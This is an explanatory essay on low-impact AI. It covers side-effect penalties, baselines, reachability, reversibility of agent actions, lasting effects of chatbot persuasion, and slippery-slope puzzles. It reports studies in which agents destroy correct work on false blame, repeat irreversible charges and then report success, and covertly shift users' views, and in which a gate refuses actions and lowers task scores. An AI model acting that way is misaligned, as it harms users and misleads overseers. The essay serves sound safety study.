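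Averaging also has a drawback. In an example from the 2020 paper, a person walks into a room and has a 10% chance of knocking over a vase. The agent should leave the person alone when the vase is going to fall, and should not break the vase when it would otherwise stay intact. Telling these cases apart requires comparing what the agent does with what would have happened on that particular occasion without it. A simulation can replay the same random events without the agent, but it is unclear how anyone could do this outside a simulation.

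### Keeping future tasks possible

The 2020 paper's main proposal is based on the idea that side effects matter because people may want something else done in the same place afterwards. For example, a robot that breaks a vase can never put flowers in it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore reward the agent for remaining able to complete possible future tasks, and draw those tasks at random from all the states it might have to reach.

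On its own, this reward brings interference back. Any future task that needs the sushi becomes impossible once the diner has eaten it, so the agent takes the sushi. The remedy is an imaginary second agent that has done nothing since the start. For each future task, let $n$ be the number of steps the real agent would need and $n'$ the number the idle one would need. In a world without chance events, the real agent's credit for the task is

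$$\gamma^{\max(n,\,n')}$$

where $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1, so that slower completion earns less. If the real agent needs 3 steps and the idle one 5, the credit is $\gamma^5$, and the real agent gains nothing by being faster. If the idle agent could never complete the task because the diner has eaten the sushi, the credit is zero whatever the real agent does, and it has no reason to save the dish.

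The paper also defines an *interference incentive* exactly. It exists if some course of action would earn more than the baseline course when the task reward is removed and only the extra reward for future tasks remains. The researchers proved that their method creates no such incentive in worlds without chance events. In the sushi world, the agent interfered once per episode without the idle comparison and never with it. With a neural network, which can handle larger worlds than exact calculation, the comparison cut the rate from 0.64 to 0.05 per episode. The network was less reliable at avoiding side effects, and in a separate test the agent still broke the vase about once in eight episodes.

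### After the gridworlds

Researchers did not settle on one baseline. *Low-impact agency*, a review by Naiff and Goel (2023), suggested a compromise based on time. An agent should close the door it has just opened but not try to reverse changes it made long ago, because other people may have made decisions that depend on them. That seems right, and it is a reason to consider when a change happened as well as how large it was.

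*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses stepwise inaction, for the reasons Turner and colleagues gave in 2019: it avoids penalizing the agent repeatedly for one action or penalizing it for not acting. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) makes low impact one of five ranked objectives, using an extension of Turner's measure.

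According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly looked for side effects when they evaluate agents built from language models. ToolEmu replaces the agent's real tools with a language model that imitates them, so that risky actions can be found without doing damage. Other systems check actions while the agent works. POLAR, for example, blocks actions that are hard to reverse. The baseline is often easy to choose for a single command, since a file stays where it was if the agent does not delete it. It is harder to choose for an agent that keeps a server running, whose position is more like the driver's.

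### Does a baseline favour the status quo?

An impact measure can discourage improvements as well as damage. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and discovers a way to capture carbon dioxide from the air at no cost. The AI should capture it, but an impact penalty would encourage the AI to leave it in the air.

The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord devised two tests for status quo bias in *The Reversal Test* (2006). If somebody thinks it would be bad to raise some quantity, the *reversal test* is to ask whether it would also be bad to lower it. Anyone who answers yes should explain why the present level is the best one, and if they don't, we should suspect status quo bias. A penalty on every change in carbon dioxide treats a fall as being as bad as an equal rise, but hardly anyone could explain why today's level is ideal.

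Bostrom and Ord's *double reversal test* adds a story in which a chemical in the water is about to lower everyone's intelligence, and a permanent therapy would raise it by the same amount. Most people would accept the therapy. Years later the chemical is about to disappear, which would leave everyone cleverer than before. If nobody would then want to reverse the therapy, there is good reason to think it would have been worth having even without the chemical.

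The three baselines perform differently in a similar example about the plant. Suppose carbon dioxide is at 420 parts per million and a dying forest is about to add 10.

- With the starting state as baseline, the AI removes 10 to keep the level at 420. When the forest recovers and the level drops to 410, the AI has a reason to release 10 again. This is the pattern the double reversal test is meant to expose.
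- With inaction since the start, the AI has no reason to remove the gas unless its task requires it. If it does remove the gas, it has a reason to put it back, as with the rescued vase.
- With stepwise inaction, the AI also needs a task before it will remove anything, but it has no reason to put the gas back afterwards.

So stepwise inaction preserves an improvement once somebody has asked for it, though it still discourages improvements that nobody requested.

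The best reply is that a baseline need not imply that the status quo is good. Vika told a reader that the baseline represents what happens by default, and that specifying what should happen usually requires human input about the particular environment. A designer who wants less carbon dioxide can reward a system for removing it, and a large enough reward will outweigh the penalty. On this view, the penalty limits what a system does unasked, and people can still change the status quo as much as they like.

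There is also a partial answer to the reversal test. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses the term *baseline value* for the value people would get if nobody deployed the agent, and treats anything lower as detrimental. It compares this baseline with a course of events unrelated to human preferences, which typically has far lower value. The baseline is higher because people have been improving their surroundings and because they evolved to suit them, which is why they want oxygen on a planet that has it. A large change made without regard to what people want is therefore likely to be for the worse, whichever direction it takes.

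This answer is strong for a kitchen or a factory floor, which people have arranged to suit themselves, but much weaker for diseases or the amount of carbon dioxide in the air, which nobody chose. Turner and colleagues observed that each baseline rests on a different assumption about how the world comes to suit people's goals: for the starting state, that it already does; for inaction, that processes already under way will bring this about; and for stepwise inaction, that people and other processes keep adjusting to what the agent does. Where none of these assumptions holds, the penalty protects something that may not deserve protection.

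Lindner and colleagues suggest using a high penalty as a signal for the system to ask its designer for feedback, which would avoid much of this difficulty. The plant's AI would then report that it had found a free way to capture carbon dioxide, and wait for someone to decide.

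## What it takes to undo a change

The plant's AI can afford to wait for an answer, because the carbon dioxide will still be there tomorrow. Waiting matters less when somebody can easily undo the action afterwards. But people mean at least three things by undoing a change. Suppose a booking agent cancels a customer's hotel room by mistake, the week before a wedding at the same hotel:

- *Return to the same state*: the agent gets back the same room for the same nights at the same price.
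- *Keeping options open*: the room has gone, but the customer can still do what they could have done before, such as sleep at the hotel and attend the wedding.
- *Compensation*: the customer has to stay across town, and the company pays for the taxis.

An action can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, paying for taxis may satisfy the customer, but it doesn't bring the room back.

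### Counting what can still be reached

Research on impact measures has turned return and open options into formulas. Both formulas use *reachability*, which Krakovna and colleagues define as

$$R(x; y) = \max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

Here $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps the agent takes to get from state $x$ to state $y$ under its policy $\pi$, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount for delay. If $\gamma_r$ is 0.9, a state the agent can be sure of reaching in three steps has a reachability of $0.9^3$, or about 0.73. If $\gamma_r$ is 1, delay doesn't matter, and $R$ is the agent's best chance of ever reaching $y$.

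*Unreachability* asks only whether the agent can get from the current state $s_t$ to the baseline state $s'_t$:

$$d_{UR}(s_t; s'_t) = 1 - R(s_t; s'_t)$$

*Relative reachability* asks the same question about each of the $n$ possible states, $z_1$ to $z_n$. It takes the loss of reachability compared with the baseline, ignores any gains, and averages:

$$d_{RR} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\big(0,\, R(s'_t; z_i) - R(s_t; z_i)\big)$$

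Suppose a world has ten states, all reachable from the baseline, and only seven remain reachable after the agent acts. Without discounting, each lost state adds 1 to the sum and the others add 0, so the penalty is 3/10, or 0.3. If the agent had cut off nine states, the penalty would be 0.9. Unreachability would be 1 in both cases, as long as the baseline state was among those lost.

A plain reversible-or-not test fails in the Box gridworld, where a box stands between the agent and its goal. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box down into a corner, where it is permanently stuck. On a slightly longer route, the agent pushes the box to the right and could later push it back. But pushing it back leaves the agent on the other side of the box, so the agent can't restore the exact starting arrangement after taking either route. Unreachability is at its maximum on both, so it gives the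 agent no reason to take the longer one.

Krakovna and colleagues gave the agent 50 points for reaching the goal and took away 1 for each move. With unreachability as the penalty, the agent pushed the box into the corner under all three baselines, as it did with no penalty. With relative reachability, it took the safer route. For the same reason, an agent penalized for unreachability that had broken one vase would get no further penalty for breaking another ninety-nine.

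Which states are lost also matters, and counting options can miss this. *Empowerment*, an older measure, scores how many states an agent can reliably bring about. If an agent replaced a dish of sushi with a vase, its empowerment might stay the same, although nobody could get the sushi back. Relative reachability would register the loss because it checks each state separately.

The formula still treats all states as equally important, which people don't. Krakovna and colleagues suggest adding weights, perhaps learned from human feedback. A harder problem is that the formula measures which states the *agent* can reach. If Ruth's assistant could lower her support again, the formula would count no loss there. To protect Ruth, it would have to count the states she can reach by her own choices.

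*Attainable utility*, the measure that Turner and colleagues introduced in 2019, replaces states with goals:

$$d_{AU} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \left| V_j(s_t) - V_j(s'_t) \right|$$

There are $m$ goals, each a possible reward function, and $V_j(s)$ is the most reward the agent could collect from state $s$ if it pursued goal $j$. With two goals, an action that lowers the agent's prospects for one by 4 and raises them for the other by 2 gets a penalty of 3, the average of the two changes. Counting gains as well as losses made agents less likely to disable an off switch in one of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, but it can also discourage an agent from improving anything. In the Box world, attainable utility worked as well as relative reachability.

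Exact relative reachability requires comparing every pair of states, which is impractical in anything much larger than a gridworld. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, applied the attainable utility method to SafeLife, a collection of randomly generated levels built on Conway's Game of Life. In that game, cells on a grid live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive, so a small disturbance can spread a long way. The agent avoided many side effects, with modest overhead, when its designers penalised changes in its ability to pursue a single randomly generated goal. That goal was unrelated to what the designers wanted to protect. The penalty probably worked anyway because damaging the surroundings changes what an agent can achieve for almost any goal.

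### What an open option is worth

Two papers gave economists a reason to care about keeping options open. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers whether to develop a natural area that nobody could restore afterwards. *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) studies irreversible choices more generally. Both papers show that someone who replaces uncertain benefits with their average will make irreversible choices too readily when better information is coming.

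Suppose an irreversible project gains 10 with probability 0.6 and loses 10 otherwise. Acting now is worth

$$0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times (-10) = 2$$

Alternatively, the planners can pay 1 for a study that will tell them which outcome to expect, and build only if the news is good. Waiting is then worth

$$0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0 - 1 = 5$$

The project looked worthwhile on average, but waiting is better by 3, even if the planners don't mind risk. The study lets them avoid the loss of 10, which they could not do once they had built.

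This result depends on three assumptions. The first is that the planners will learn something from the study. If they learned nothing from it, waiting would be worth only 1, and they should build at once. If the study gave the right answer 80% of the time, waiting would be worth 3, but below 70% they should again build at once. Popper's case for small steps has the same weakness, since it also depends on learning something.

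The result also assumes that the planners cannot undo the project. If they could remove a failed project for 2, with no other loss, acting now would be worth 5.2, slightly more than waiting. Finally, the planners must still be able to build after the study. Delay can close options too, for example if the project is meant to save a dying species.

### When software agents press undo

The same reasoning applies to AI agents that send emails, book travel and edit files. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) discusses what happens when a user changes the instructions halfway through an agent's task. If the agent has only created a file, it can delete the file. If it has booked a ticket, it can compensate by cancelling and paying a fee. If it has made a non-refundable payment, it cannot fully satisfy the new instructions, however well it plans from then on.

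This follows almost directly from the definitions, but it matters in practice. A better model cannot unsend an email, though designers can make it easier to act on a change of mind by building tools that can undo actions, or by having the agent leave irreversible steps until late in the task.

Somebody then has to decide which actions are irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose five classes, each with a default rule for how freely an agent may act:

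| Class | When it applies | Default rule |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Act |
| R1, restorable | The agent has a record of the earlier state and can put it back, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action gives an acceptable equivalent at a limited cost | Ask, or use an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery takes a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
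| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or compensate for it | Never act alone |

The researchers drafted labels for 536 tools that AI agents can call. They judged that 333 of the tools have no effect and that 115 of the other 203 have irreversible effects. They ran only a few of the tools, so these counts describe their labels rather than observed behavior. One researcher later reviewed 148 of the labels with help from an AI, agreed with 75, and moved 67 tools to a higher class and 6 to a lower one. Some of the differences came from assumptions about who might have seen a change and who could reverse it.

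The tools the researchers did run show why it is hard to assign a label from a tool's name. For example, what is lost by closing a browser tab depends on the browser and the type of text box. When the researchers reopened a closed tab, unsaved text in a plain text box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Unsaved text in a richer editor was lost in all three.

The most important result is that a successful restoration can destroy later work. Suppose an agent edits a shared file by mistake, and a colleague then changes another part of it. Restoring the saved copy brings back the file exactly as it was before the mistake, but deletes the colleague's work. This happened in all eight trials that included a later edit. A program that removed only the agent's edit kept the colleague's work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, and stopped without changing anything when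 they were on the same line. Similarly, in a database test, deleting a table that the agent had created returned the database to its original state, but destroyed a row that somebody had since added.

Those restorations were perfect under the unreachability formula with the starting state as baseline. Returning to the starting state can therefore be the wrong aim as well as a demanding one. A better aim is the state things would be in now if the agent had not made its mistake, which would include the colleague's work. If a televised debate would have raised Ruth's support to 60 anyway, undoing the hidden push would mean getting her to 60, and putting her back at 40 would be another manipulation.

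Agents can also do something irreversible twice because they don't know that it worked the first time. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) ran 25,930 trials in which agents posted announcements, charged customers and sent emails through simulated services that sometimes failed. When an action had gone through but the confirmation was lost, leading models usually checked before trying again, and they duplicated the action in only 0.5% of trials. When the original request was still on its way, the check found nothing, and the models duplicated the action in 56% of trials. When the network delivered a request twice, the figure was 74%. In 90% of the trials with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

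Li counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent refunds it, because the customer was still charged twice.

Waiting helped only when it brought information, as in the economists' argument. When late requests always arrived after 90 seconds, waiting two minutes before checking raised the share of fully correct trials from 38% to 99%. When they could take anywhere from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour raised it only to 84%. Changing the services worked better. When every service accepted a key that identified repeated requests, duplicates across the tested faults fell from 28% to 4%, because the agents nearly always used the keys.

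Undoing a change can itself cause damage. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) let agents complete a task correctly or inherit correct work, then falsely blamed that work for a later problem. In one case, a manager blamed a valid security certificate for a fault on a website. An agent recognised that removing the certificate would cut off secure access to the site, but removed it anyway. The worst of the 14 models damaged correct work in 60% of runs.

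The researchers then added a gate that held back deletions, rollbacks and similar actions until the agent cited new evidence or a user confirmed a second time. Across two models and four software set-ups, the share of runs with damage fell from 41.9% to 11.9%. The agents still accepted the false blame in 23% of runs, but the gate made it harder for them to act on it. Instructing the agents to find new evidence before reversing finished work did nearly as well, with damage in 13.2% of runs. Every accusation was false, so the tests don't measure how often the gate would delay a repair that was needed.

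A stricter gate can lower task performance. The gate in *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) refuses an action unless it can find a sufficiently reliable way to reverse it. *POLAR* tested the gate with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. The gate raised the average task score in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. Four weaker models did better on the airline tasks, but the strongest model's score dropped from 0.66 to 0.54 on those tasks and from 0.38 to 0.17 in the shop. The scores don't measure how much harm the gate prevented, so some of the loss may have been worth it. Still, customers often ask for actions that nobody can reverse, and option value is a reason to ask for more evidence before such an action rather than to refuse it.

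### Do changes in people wear off?

Unlike a change to a file, a change of opinion may reverse by itself. Results from two 2026 experiments seem to conflict on this. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, from April, found shifts that lasted two weeks, while *Deflecting the Value Compass*, from September, found shifts that had receded by the next task. The effect sizes below, written *d*, are differences measured in standard deviations.

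| | April 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 53, of whom 47 returned; recruited at the University of Hong Kong | 200 adults in the United States |
| Chatbot's instructions | Move the person's moral rating without saying so | Help the person think, and recommend nothing |
| Length of conversation | 5 minutes per scenario | Up to 10 minutes |
| What people rated | The same scenarios each time | General values, with new statements each time |
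| Comparison | Chats on neutral topics | Reading a fixed AI text |
| Effect straight afterwards | *d* = 0.83 (more lenient), 1.58 (stricter) | *d* = 0.37 to 0.51 |
| Next measurement | 14 to 16 days later | After one more task in the same session |
| Effect at that point | *d* = 1.05 (more lenient), 2.07 or 2.27 (stricter) | Near zero |

(The April paper gives 2.07 in its summary and 2.27 in its results.)

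In the April experiment, people rated how immoral an act was, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly, on a scale from 1 to 9. The chatbot tried to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5. Ratings it tried to lower went from 7.5 to 7.0 immediately afterwards and 6.8 two weeks later. Among the 26 people analysed whose ratings it tried to raise, ratings went from 3.2 to 4.4 and then 4.7. The paper describes the effect as strengthening, but the differences between the second and third ratings were not statistically significant.

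The large effect sizes compare people with their own earlier ratings. The researchers also compared persuasive conversations with neutral ones, using an index of how far each rating had moved relative to its starting point. At two weeks, that difference was much smaller (*d* = 0.41) and only just significant.

Extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle when people give them again, even without any persuasion, and the chatbot was pushing towards the middle. Straight after the conversations, only the ratings that the chatbot had targeted had moved, which is good evidence that the persuasion worked. By the follow-up, however, ratings in the neutral condition that had started above 5 had fallen too. Some of the lasting drop towards leniency would therefore probably have appeared without the chatbot, and the experiment doesn't show how much.

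In the September experiment, people gave advice on a stranger's dilemma, such as whether to take a better job in a city where the stranger's partner didn't want to live. Some first talked it over with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, while a comparison group read a fixed text instead. One task later, the gap between the chatbot and comparison groups had shrunk from 0.31 to 0.43 points to between −0.06 and +0.08. The chatbot groups had moved back by 0.20 to 0.27 points, but part of the gap closed because the comparison group rose by about 0.11.

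The length of the delay can't explain why the results differ, since the effect that lasted had far longer to fade. The chatbots' instructions may explain some of the difference. A chatbot that argues about a manager's conduct gives people reasons they can remember, whereas a conversation about somebody else's dilemma may only bring certain values to mind for a while. The measures probably matter too. The people in Hong Kong rated the same eight scenarios three times and may have remembered their arguments or their earlier answers. The Americans faced a new dilemma and new statements each time, so a lasting change would have shown up only if it carried over to other questions. *Deflecting the Value Compass* suggests that duration depends on what shifts and on how the conversation shifts it. The samples also differed in age and culture. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving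 both kinds of instruction to similar people, then testing them on both the old scenarios and new ones after two weeks.

An average that returns to its earlier level can also hide other changes. By the last measurement in September, the average priorities of people in the chatbot groups had mostly gone back, but these people had come to differ less from one another, relative to the comparison group, in how strongly they ranked some values above others.

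Neither experiment tested whether anybody could undo the shift. Removing the cause may not be enough, since a social media feed's effect on opinions can remain after people switch it off. To test this directly, researchers could tell half the participants what the chatbot had been trying to do, give them the arguments it left out, and measure everyone again. They should also compare the participants with people who never had the persuasive conversation, because a participant may have found good reasons to change their view during those two weeks.

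## The speed of change and the problem of small steps

Somebody has to notice a change before anyone can undo it, and whether they do depends partly on how fast it happens. There are several ways to measure speed. Suppose Omar has his ten exchanges in one evening, and another user, Nadia, has the same ten over ten weeks. Both move 3 points per exchange, but Omar moves 30 points in a week and Nadia moves 3. Another way is to compare a change with people's ability to notice it and adapt to it, as the economic historian Karl Polanyi did when writing about the enclosure of English common land. By that measure, 3 points a week may be slow for Nadia, who checks the sources, and fast for a child who believes whatever the assistant says.

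When designers set limits on change, it matters whether they measure it per exchange or over a longer period. An assistant that has fifty exchanges a day with someone could keep to a limit of 0.1 points per exchange and still move them 5 points in a day.

### One destination at two speeds

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026) reports that the company reversed this decision within 24 hours because so many paying customers asked for the model back. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February, and this time it went ahead. Both decisions led to a ChatGPT without GPT-4o, but the first took effect overnight, while the second came six months later with two weeks' notice.

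The complaints about the first removal help explain why people value slowness. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of the backlash, describes users who had learned the model's quirks and built their work around them. One called losing it without notice "a huge blow to business". In its January announcement, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that some users had "needed more time to transition key use cases". People can usually rebuild a working routine, but they need time to do it.

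More notice wouldn't resolve every complaint about losing a model. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who had felt the model was like a friend and cried all morning when it was removed. Notice might have softened that loss but wouldn't have prevented it. The same user asked OpenAI to let people choose the earlier model, which is a request for a say in the decision. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) found that notice periods and the pace of retirement belonged to one theme in users' posts. Posts about experiences with the model or trust in the company made up 30% of those it could classify.

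The two removals differed in more than speed. The delay gave users time to adapt, and it also gave OpenAI time to improve the replacement models. By February it had released GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which it considered good enough to make the switch workable. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), only 0.1% of users still picked GPT-4o on any given day, though that figure probably understates the demand, since OpenAI had restored the model only for paying subscribers.

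### When slowness protects people

A more general argument for slowness is that it limits how far an influence can move someone before anybody stops it. If the influence moves them $r$ points a day, and it takes $D$ days for anybody to notice and stop it, they move $r \times D$ points. With a check every 30 days, an influence of 1 point a day can move someone 30 points between checks, while an influence of 0.1 points a day can move them only 3.

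This argument assumes that $D$ stays the same when the influence slows down, which is true of a monthly check but often false of people's own attention. Suppose someone notices only once they have moved 10 points. At 1 point a day they notice after 10 days, and at 0.1 points a day after 100 days, but they have moved 10 points either way. If they notice only sudden jumps, they may never notice the slower influence. Slowness therefore protects people best when somebody checks on a schedule and has a record of where things started.

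### Bounded influence

Kanwal and Tran include a limit on the speed of change in *Constructive Alignment*, their proposal for AI systems that affect what people want. They assume that preferences come in layers, from momentary wants to lasting values, change over time, and form partly through interaction. An AI system can't avoid influencing such preferences, so Kanwal and Tran want it to improve people's well-being within limits on how it may change them.

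They call one of these limits *bounded influence*. It depends on the gap between a person's expected preferences with the system and without it:

$$\Delta_\theta(t; \pi, \pi_0) = d\big(\bar\theta_t^{\,\pi},\; \bar\theta_t^{\,\pi_0}\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy, $\pi_0$ is the baseline policy, $\bar\theta_t^{\,\pi}$ and $\bar\theta_t^{\,\pi_0}$ are the preferences the person can be expected to have at time $t$ under each of them, and $d$ is a measure of distance. The agent's policy is acceptable only if it meets two conditions:

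$$\Delta_\theta(t; \pi, \pi_0) \le \delta_{\max} \text{ for all } t, \qquad \sum_{t=0}^{T} \Delta_\theta(t; \pi, \pi_0) \le B$$

Kanwal and Tran intend the first condition to limit the speed of change and the second to limit the total. The case of Ruth and Omar showed that the first condition doesn't measure speed, but it keeps the person within a fixed distance of where they would otherwise have been. If $\delta_{\max}$ is 10, a system that adds 0.1 points a day has to stop on day 100.

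To limit speed, a designer would have to cap the growth of the gap. For an opinion on a single scale, let $g_t$ be the gap at time $t$, starting from zero. Then

$$|g_{t+1} - g_t| \le \delta \quad\text{implies}\quad |g_T| \le T\delta$$

With a limit of 0.1 points a day, the gap can reach $365 \times 0.1 = 36.5$ points after a year without the system ever breaking the limit. That is more than Ruth's jump.

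The second condition would catch this drift, but because it adds up the gap every day, it keeps counting a change for as long as the change lasts. Suppose an assistant gives someone a good argument that permanently moves them 1 point. After 100 days, that point has used up a budget of 100. To stay within the budget after that, the assistant would have to talk the person out of their new view, much as the robot put the rescued vase back on the belt. Adding up each day's movement instead of each day's gap would count the point only once.

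The formula can also miss large pushes, because it compares averages. A system equally likely to push someone's opinion up or down by 30 points would leave their expected opinion unchanged, so the gap would be zero.

Kanwal and Tran leave the baseline and the sizes of the limits open. They suggest that an AI tutor may be better compared with a human tutor than with a student who learned nothing. They also concede that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where a person's existing path involves addiction or discrimination, since staying close to that baseline would preserve much of the harm.

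### A thousand steps, each worth taking

The drift to 36.5 points has a well-known counterpart in philosophy. Quinn (1990), in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, imagined a man who wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. In White's (2017) account, the device has a dial that runs from 0 to 1,000. Once a week the man may turn it up by one setting and receive $10,000, but he may never turn it down. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, though he can between distant ones. At 1,000 he would be in so much pain that he would give back all $10 million to switch the device off.

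At every setting, the man prefers the next one, which feels the same and comes with more money. Yet he prefers setting 0 to setting 1,000. These circular preferences violate the standard theory of rational choice, which is puzzling because they seem perfectly ordinary. University of Reading's *Why long term climate choices are hard to make* (2026) uses the same story and notes that many philosophers think the mistake is to consider each turn of the dial by itself.

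Arntzenius and McCarthy (1997), in *Self torture and group beneficence*, argue that Quinn's reasoning goes wrong and that the standard theory can stay as it is. Simple arithmetic supports them. If $v(n)$ is how good it is for the man to be at setting $n$ with the money he has earned, then

$$v(1000) - v(0) = \sum_{n=0}^{999} \big[v(n+1) - v(n)\big]$$

The left side is negative, so at least one term on the right must be negative too. This means at least one turn of the dial leaves him worse off, even if he can't feel it.

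Arntzenius and McCarthy also suggest how he could find out. Before he starts, he tries the settings many times in different orders and describes the pain each time. He might call one setting "moderately painful" in 3.7% of the trials and the next higher setting in 4%, and call both "slightly painful" the rest of the time. The difference is evidence that the higher setting hurts a little more. He should stop when the extra pain he can expect is no longer worth the money.

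In *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, Tenenbaum and Raffman raise several objections. One is that the man may care only about how he feels now, not about the words he would use on other occasions. Another uses the example of a smoker for whom each cigarette gives the same pleasure and carries the same tiny, independent risk of causing cancer. The smoker faces an identical choice each time, so the standard theory seems to allow only smoking every cigarette or none. But it seems reasonable to smoke a few and then quit.

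Their strongest objection concerns Barry, who has mild back pain. Researchers offer him $100,000 for a single injection that will make the pain imperceptibly worse. Surely he may accept, even if his pain is already at the level where the self-torturer ought to stop. But if the standard theory requires the self-torturer to refuse the next turn, it must also require Barry to refuse the injection, because the pain and the money are the same.

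Tenenbaum and Raffman's own solution begins with projects such as writing a book. The project requires enough hours of work but no particular hour, so someone who skips every unnecessary hour will never finish. It also permits the writer to work now, even when reading the newspaper would be more pleasant and would make no difference to the book. Similarly, the wish for a life relatively free of pain requires the self-torturer to stop somewhere in an acceptable range, and it permits him to refuse an offer that would be worth taking on its own. If he goes too far, his mistake is in the whole series of choices and need not be in any one of them.

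The argument is still disputed, partly over whether the puzzle is only a version of the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else. Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffaman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, replies that the argument fails for most vague projects and for the self-torturer. Anyone who thinks that each setting has a definite value will also find the arithmetic above hard to resist.

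The two solutions suggest different ways to judge influence on people. If Arntzenius and McCarthy are right, better measurement can find the harmful steps, because many observations can reveal an effect that nobody feels. If Tenenbaum and Raffman are right, there may be no harmful step, and only a limit on the whole series will help. On either view, that someone didn't mind the last step is a poor reason to allow a thousand more. This applies to Leo, whose betting limit rose each week by an amount that looked harmless, and to the life-changing decisions that the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit called *drifting*.

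Tenenbaum and Raffman add a variant in which the man forgets each turn of the dial and thinks an accidental injury is causing his pain. His choices then seem reasonable, even though he ends up in agony, because he doesn't know that they form a series he could stop. A person whose assistant influences them slowly and secretly is in much the same position.

### When the steps change the person

The self-torturer at least wants the same things at the end as at the start, so he can regret what he did. The essay *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* describes a case where each step changes what the person wants. Gandhi would refuse to take a pill that turned him into a murderer, even for $1 million. But suppose someone offers him $1 million to take a pill that makes him only 1% less reluctant to murder. He could give the money to charity and would still be a pacifist, so he accepts.

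Gandhi might decide that five of these pills would be safe. But the person who decides about the sixth pill is already 5% less reluctant to kill, and cares a little less about staying a pacifist. If each version of Gandhi is comfortable with losing another five points, his reluctance falls from 100 to 95, then to 90, and reaches zero after twenty rounds.

Asking for consent doesn't prevent this, since Gandhi agrees freely to each pill and knows what it does. Asking him afterward whether he approves may not help either. Another of Kanwal and Tran's limits, *reflective endorsement*, requires that people not be too dissatisfied with a trajectory when they judge it by their final preferences, but the murderous Gandhi might be satisfied. Bounded influence does better because it still compares him with the man he would have been without the pills.

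The essay proposes that Gandhi fix a line in advance. He could swear to take only five pills, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he takes a sixth. The friend is useful because Gandhi at 95% would want to move the line to 90%. The essay calls such a line a *Schelling fence*, after the Schelling point, an option that people settle on because it stands out. For example, someone playing a computer game at midnight can always tell themselves that ten more minutes won't matter. If they decided earlier in the evening to stop at midnight, they can reason that there is no other obvious place to stop after that, and that they would probably play all night if they continued.

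Quinn's answer to his own puzzle was similar. According to *The real puzzle of the self-torturer*, he held that a reasonable strategy still binds a person later if it correctly anticipated what would happen. Michael Bratman argued that if the self-torturer gives up a plan to stop at setting 25, he should expect to continue to 1,000 and regret it. Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that he might simply stop at 26, with more money and no noticeable increase in pain, and they ask what would be irrational about that. This reply is good for the self-torturer, who can judge setting 26 as well as he could judge 25, but weaker for Gandhi, because every pill makes him a worse judge of where to stop.

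Small steps can also take away people's power to stop the change. In another of the essay's examples, 49% of a country's people are atheists who hate religion, and the other 51% are split evenly among 51 small religions. Each religion may see little reason to object when the government bans one of the others. But after three bans, only 48% of the population belongs to a religion that is still legal, and the atheists can outvote them. Some researchers fear that societies could lose control to AI systems through steps that look equally minor.

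### Whether small influences add up in practice

The figure of 36.5 points assumes that every day's shift lasts. Suppose instead that 5% of the gap fades each day while the system continues to add 0.1 points:

$$g_{t+1} = 0.95\, g_t + 0.1$$

The gap then levels off at 2 points, because at that size the amount that fades each day equals the amount the system adds. How far a slow influence can move someone therefore depends on both the size of each step and how long its effects last.

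In an eight-week experiment, Velez and colleagues found no sign that a chatbot's influence built up over time. The chatbot quietly argued against people's views on universal basic income, and the researchers measured opinion every week. The weekly estimates of its effect stayed between −0.020 and 0.023 standard deviations, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero. The researchers also predicted, from earlier conversations, who would give the chatbot the most opportunities to persuade them. The top third had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, but their opinions did not shift more.

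To show what the final effects would mean in a vote, the team counted how many of the participants who completed the final survey supported an income of $1,500 a month. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support by 1 percentage point in the intended direction (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7), so the effect may have been zero on this measure. A single openly persuasive conversation moved support by 21 points (95% confidence interval 16.9 to 24.9).

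This comparison doesn't show that slow or secret influence is weak in itself, because speed, secrecy and the amount of argument all differed at once. The covert chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of its conversations, with a median of 54 words on the subject each time, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The study also measured the open conversation's effect as soon as it ended, so nobody knows how much of the 21 points would have lasted.

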